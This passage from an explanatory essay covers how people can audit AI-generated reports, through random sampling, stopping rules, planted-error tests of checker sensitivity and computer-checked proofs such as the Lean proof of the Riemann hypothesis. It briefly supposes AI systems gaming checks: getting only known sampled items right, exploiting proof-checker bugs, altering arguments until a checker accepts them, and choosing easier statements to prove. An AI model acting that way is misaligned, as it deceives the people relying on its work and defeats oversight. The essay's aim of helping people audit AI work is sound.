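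Results from the two kinds of sample need to be interpreted separately. If ten of the 50 worst transcripts are damning, it does not follow that 20% of all transcripts are. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a search for difficult cases cannot measure average performance. They add that passing a targeted test certifies a system only if the auditor's search is good enough to find a weakness if one exists.

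### When to stop

A checker who looks at the results after every item and stops when they seem good enough will reach the wrong conclusion more often than the stated error rate suggests. With ordinary statistical tests, someone who keeps checking for a significant result will eventually get one by chance. Zhou and colleagues note that practitioners often test AI systems on only 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way which cases to add and when to stop.

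Some methods let auditors check the evidence as often as they like by treating it like winnings from a series of bets. Lindeman and Stark give a version that needs only a calculator. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the vote. The auditors start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each sampled vote for the winner, and multiply it by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. They stop and accept the result if the score rises above 9.9, and they count every ballot if it falls below 0.011. Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would bring the score to 10.15 and end the audit. If the reported winner really lost, the score has at most about a 10% chance of ever reaching 9.9, however often the auditors look at it.

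Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to audits in which the tester chooses each case based on earlier results. In their experiments, 20 cases were sometimes enough for a sound conclusion. A reader without statistical training can get much of the benefit by writing down the sample size before starting and checking every item in the sample.

### What to sample, and when to draw it

The unit that auditors sample can greatly change their workload. Stark (2023) estimates that, if the results were accurate, an audit of a presidential election in California at a 5% risk limit would need about 70 ballots when sampling individual ballots, but about 26,700 when sampling whole batches. Ballots in one batch tend to share the same problems, so reading a second hundred from the same batch adds little information.

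AI reports have the same difficulty. Suppose a report makes 50 statements about each of 100 suppliers, and the AI system misread two suppliers' files so badly that every statement about them is wrong. A perfect checker has a 6% chance of finding an error by reading all 150 statements about three random suppliers, and a 95% chance by reading 150 statements chosen at random from the whole report. The second method takes longer because the checker has to open many more files, but checking only one or two statements per supplier is still a much better use of time.

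The reader should draw the sample only after the report is final. An AI system or consulting firm given a list of the 50 statements to be checked can get those right and neglect the others. The doctoral student in Merced published his readings first so that anyone could confirm that they did not change during the audit. The reader of a report can take the same precaution by saving a copy, numbering the statements and then rolling dice to choose the sample. Examples highlighted in the report can't replace a random sample, because the report's writer chose them.

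### Letting an expert redo a few items

People who rely on an AI-generated audit but cannot judge its statements can pay an expert to redo a sample from the original evidence, preferably without seeing the AI's answers first. This mainly raises sensitivity, the share of wrong items the checker recognises. If 2% of items are wrong and an expert recognises 90% of those, a sample of 165 gives a 95% chance of finding an error. At 20 minutes per item, that takes 55 hours. A beginner who recognises only 16.7% of wrong items and spends 5 minutes on each item would need 75 hours for the same chance. These times are invented, but they show that a slow, careful checker can need fewer hours overall than a fast one who misses most errors.

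A spot checker's expertise has to match the subject. Dong and colleagues describe a biology video whose narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts, who had teaching experience but were not necessarily biologists, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI system caught the mistake.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, by Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), sets out a protocol for auditing AI agents that concentrates checking on "load-bearing" records, the ones the conclusion depends on. The auditor repeats the checks on these records with different tools and treats any disagreement as a finding. If a report's conclusion rests on ten facts, checking all ten will usually be more useful than checking ten random statements out of 5,000. The reader still has to decide which facts those are, rather than simply accept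 the report's own list.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

Calculating a sample size requires some idea of the checker's sensitivity, and asking checkers how good they are does not provide one. A better way is to plant known errors in the material and count how many the checker catches. The experiment by Dong and colleagues shows how this works.

The experts first watched 12 teaching videos and rated each on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's ratings and reasons, and marked how far they agreed with each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points out of five. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the planted errors. An expert was counted as catching an error if they gave the changed rating an agreement score of 1 or 2.

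| Ratings the experts judged | Share they rejected |
|---|---|
| All 26 planted errors | 44% |
| Planted errors of two points | 29% |
| Planted errors of three points | 41% |
| Planted errors of four points | 55% |
| Correct AI ratings (false alarms) | 10% |

The experts missed nearly half of even the largest errors. They had formed their own opinion of each video first, which probably helped. Most readers of an AI audit have no such opinion. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste. The experts' own ratings agreed only moderately, and a single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided which ratings were correct. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

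Planting errors takes expertise too. Dong and colleagues altered 34 ratings but discarded eight, for reasons such as unclear consensus among the experts or an error that took outside knowledge to spot. A lay reader who wants to test a reviewer can still change a date, a sum or the name of a source, but needs to keep a list of the changes and undo them all before anyone relies on the report.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a checker's sensitivity. If the checker catches nine of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 45%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. If 2% of items are wrong, the required sample would be between 219 and 650 items.

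Sensitivity also varies with the kind of error and the paper's field. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports tests of AI systems on scientific papers with planted errors. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 53% of the errors in numbers but only 9% of those in citations. If 2% of the numbers and 2% of the citations were wrong, it would have to check 280 numbers or nearly 1,700 citations for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A version of GPT-5.5 with structured instructions caught 61% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers.

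A person can partly make up for this weakness by checking whether each source exists. *The Checking Problem* (2026) recommends that companies do this when they try out an AI tool, and that they also run the same input three times to see whether the output changes. Both tests take very little time or money.

Reviewing a random sample of an AI auditor's warnings shows how many are justified, while planting errors shows how many it misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both methods to test an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. People reviewed all 316 warnings in a random sample of 60 papers that had at least one warning, and the researchers also planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers. A company that only reviews an AI auditor's findings won't learn how many mistakes the auditor missed.

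### Publishing an auditor's error rates

The protocol by Ghanem and Al-Bander would put such measurements in the audit report. In the last step, the auditor states its "detection floor", a measure of sensitivity, and its false-alarm rate, if anyone has measured them. The protocol requires both figures or neither, because an auditor can detect every problem by flagging everything.

A reader can use both numbers to work out how much a check reduces the risk of error. Suppose 2% of items are wrong and a checker has the 44% sensitivity and 10% false-alarm rate of the teaching-video experts. About 1.3% of the items the checker passes are still wrong, so the check has removed a little over a third of the risk. A reader told only that experts reviewed the report could not have guessed that figure.

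Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the proposed protocol on a mathematical model, not on real audits. The phrase "if anyone has measured them" also leaves a large gap, since an auditor that has never tested itself has nothing to disclose. Readers can still learn from a missing figure that nobody has shown how many errors the auditor finds. The numbers would be more useful if the report also described the planted errors, since an auditor could choose easy ones.

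This kind of disclosure is easier for AI auditors, because developers can test them on hundreds of planted errors without fatigue affecting the results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Combining systems therefore helps catch more errors, but it would also add up their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

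### Sampling for what is missing

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, information that Litvak had deleted from the papers. Sampling the statements in a report cannot find omissions, just as rereading Purolea's procedures could not reveal the missing requirement. In the formula, an omission adds nothing to *p*, so a larger sample does not help.

The reader can instead sample from an independent list of requirements. Suppose a regulation contains 300 requirements and the report fails to address six of them. A reader who picks requirements at random and looks for each in the report needs to check 117 to have a 95% chance of finding a gap. Each check is mostly a search for a topic, so it may be worth going through all 300.

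Lindeman and Stark tell election auditors to confirm that the number of ballots in the manifest matches the total in the results, because the sample cannot include a ballot missing from the manifest. A reader of an AI audit can likewise compare the number of contracts in the report with the number in the company's own register.

An authentic record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because their records, though genuine, might have covered only part of the page. In most of these cases, the software had stopped reading at its size limit of about 8 million bytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol therefore requires each important record to show whether the reading was complete, which group of items it came from, and what the auditor left out and why.

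## Computer-checked proofs that no person has read

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so nobody has to read it, whereas a spot check leaves most of a report unread. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, although it was far too long for anyone to read. They still had to establish exactly which statement it proved, which was easy for a famous theorem but is harder for software. Many of the claims in an ordinary audit cannot be proved mathematically.

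### How a proof checker works

A proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers, *a* and *b*, is always even. By the definition of "even", *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k* for some whole numbers *j* and *k*. Then *a* + *b* = 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*), which is even by the same definition. Each step applies one definition or one rule of arithmetic, and a program can check that it does so correctly.

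Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that Lean uses a small trusted program called the kernel to check every proof. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it, and a longer proof only takes more computing time. A proof checker needs no opponent, whereas debate works only if an opponent can find the flaw in an argument and show it to the judge.

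### 17 million lines, certified in a day

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, every input at which the function equals zero has real part ½, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean across 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, a full-time reader would need more than 23 years. Alpöge wrote that turning it into prose would produce a "huge, unreadable document". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, puts the written versions at more than 250,000 pages.

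The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked:

- Specialists in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
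- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with a check. The checkers worked on an export that contained only data, which cannot interfere in this way.

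Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports compiling all 175,187 files, listing the assumptions behind the theorems, and running every file through Lean's kernel. A second checker, nanoda, then accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland, at MIT, recorded that nanoda took 28 minutes on a large computer and that another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

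Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had helped find the proof. The verdicts came from the proof checkers. Relying on Claude's judgment for them would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein published the scripts, and Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, so anyone who can rent a computer with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the work.

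On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reported the next day that all 794 files compiled, that the theorems matched the original statements exactly, and that six checkers had accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein ran the check without the sandbox that normally isolates it, because the computers did not allow one, but Sutherland got the same result from runs inside a sandbox.

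Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet fully explain why. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from 13 intermediate claims but proves none of them outright. A readable proof is no safer, though. Torres reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day Alpöge released the Lean code, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

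### What a person still has to check

A checker establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Four things can still go wrong.

| Possible fault | How to check for it | What people found for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement differs from the theorem | A specialist reads the statement | It is a few lines long and older than the proof |
| A definition used in the statement is wrong | A specialist reads the definitions | They are in Mathlib, which experts review |
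| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Lean lists the assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checker accepts a false proof | Other checkers examine the same proof | Several accepted it |

The third check matters because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of missing steps in a proof. The code still compiles, but the gap appears in the list of assumptions.

The statement also predates the proof, so the people who wrote it could not have adjusted it to suit this proof. A contributor to mathlib had added it "just for fun", and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared. An AI system that writes both a statement and its proof may choose a statement that is easier to prove.

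Even in this short statement, a newcomer could miss that the input 1 is excluded. The zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean assigns it one.

Other theorems take far more reading. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

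### A valid proof of too little

Suppose a software company announces a proof that its program sorts any list of payments by date. The proof is valid, and the formal statement it proves is that, for any input list, no payment in the output has a later date than the one after it. But a program that deletes every payment and returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same payments as the input.

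Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to be easier to notice. Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. Somebody trying to prove it would soon discover the mistake. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

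The small website Artificial Wasteland found this problem in its own work. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six checkers accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but that 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved. Running more checkers would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the English description.

### When a checker accepts a false proof

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that a week-old version of a second checker, nanoda, also accepted it because of a different bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer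 had adapted that part from Lean's kernel, so its agreement would not have been independent evidence. De Moura's team issued a fix for Lean an hour after receiving a report that isolated the fault.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble and knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that had passed the first. de Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, so the second checker made the deception harder. Paulson may also know of no such case because false proofs rarely pass the first checker. Breitner recalls that people found very few such bugs until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them.

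Lean's developers have since added stronger checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes two remaining weaknesses: the proof assumes that standard set theory is free of contradictions, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. A version in another programming language, con-ron, reduces the second risk. Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so an error in that proof would have had to go undetected by Lean's kernel, these two checkers and several others.

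Some people worry that an AI agent could exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three came with Lean code, so a human reader had to notice the faulty step, which a checker would have rejected. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the other manuscripts without code.

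About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but a lay reader could easily overestimate what the code established. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, so the code does not confirm the main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In mid-November Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but nobody had run them systematically.

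The written argument can also differ from the checked one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written version. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean can change the argument until the checker accepts it. Readers who need only the theorem can rely on the Lean version once somebody has confirmed its statement, but they can't rely on individual steps in the paper, because nobody has checked them.

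Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This limits automatic translation in general, but specialists can still agree on what one short statement means.

### No-crash proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers build most software from libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for tasks such as opening an image. They often test a library by fuzzing, in which a short program feeds it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. But fuzzing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. There are 256¹⁰ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 38 million years to get through them.

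In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes the method. The researchers compiled each library and an existing fuzzing test into a single program. Claude then wrote a proof about that program in Rocq, a system similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length.

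EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the scope of the results. The table shows what one of these proofs covers and leaves out.

| The proof covers | The proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The way the test program uses the library | Other ways of using the library |
| Code compiled for RISC-V chips, in a mathematical model of the chip and the Linux operating system | Code compiled for other chips, and any difference between the model and a real computer |
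| Crashes, memory errors and failures of the program's built-in checks | Wrong results that cause none of these |

This is a far stronger result than a clean fuzzing test, and the work also found hundreds of bugs. But a manager who hears that a library is "formally verified" may assume the proof covers everything the library does, much as website owners mistake a checker's score for compliance with the whole accessibility standard. *Pre-QED* shows that a library can have bugs despite such a proof, because the test program uses the library in only one way. If a test opens a file but never saves one, the proof does not cover saving. The paper provides test programs that model every permitted use of 29 libraries, for others to try to prove free of crashes.

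The choice of chip matters because most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, not RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, which Leip believes is the first such proof published. It closes the gap for one program, but the 123 libraries would still need their own proofs.

Logic errors may be the largest omission. A payroll program can pay everyone twice without crashing, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Proofs can cover these bugs if somebody writes down the correct behaviour, but few business programs have a specification as precise as the one for the zlib compression method. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version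 of zlib follows that published specification, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

### Which audit claims a proof can settle

A proof can settle an audit claim if people can define the claim's terms exactly and everything the claim depends on is inside the system. Many claims about code qualify, such as "no customer can open another customer's records", and so do some claims about money. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how developers proved that every transaction a payment system accepts can cover at least its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025. It covered a model of the system, so somebody also had to show that the real software matched the model.

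A company's books must balance, with total debits equal to total credits. An ordinary program can confirm this for one year's books by adding up the entries. A proof could establish the stronger claim that the accounting software will never record an unbalanced entry, whatever anyone types. Neither would detect an invented sale, because a fraudster can enter a matching debit and credit for it.

Other audit claims depend on judgement. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment above $10,000. A proof can show that the software enforces the limit, but not that $10,000 is the right limit for a company where fraudsters usually steal $2,000 at a time. Somebody could define a "suitable" limit as one that would have stopped 95% of past fraud, and a program could then test it, but choosing that definition is also a judgement, and a lay reader is even less likely to notice it. A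 proof also cannot establish that the auditors examined the right systems. In Purolea's case, a proof that the procedures met every requirement on the AI agent's own list would have been valid even though process validation was missing.

Even where a proof is possible, the specification can be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, examined an encryption library that its maker, Cryspen, described as formally verified. It reported an incorrect constant in the specification against which Cryspen checked the code. A week earlier, Symbolic Software had written about a bug in an underlying layer of the library that caused wrong outputs. The two companies were in an open dispute, so these accounts are one-sided. Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), accepts the need to be precise about what a company verified, against which specification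 and under which assumptions.

Announcements can also overstate what has been proved. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it was working with another company to verify all the core components of one of its systems. Gunton later explained that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, and described gaps that had since been found.

Now that AI can write the proofs, experts spend more of their time on the statements being proved. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company verifies software, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the main difficulty has moved to choosing the right specification and assumptions. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main bottleneck for people was preparing the definitions and theorem statements that a human auditor has to read. Most of the preparation time went into revising Claude's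 definitions until they were legible. A company without this expertise can still hire a specialist to read the definitions and statements. For one of the 123 libraries, the specialist would have to study the test program and the definition of a crash, but could leave the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof to the checker.
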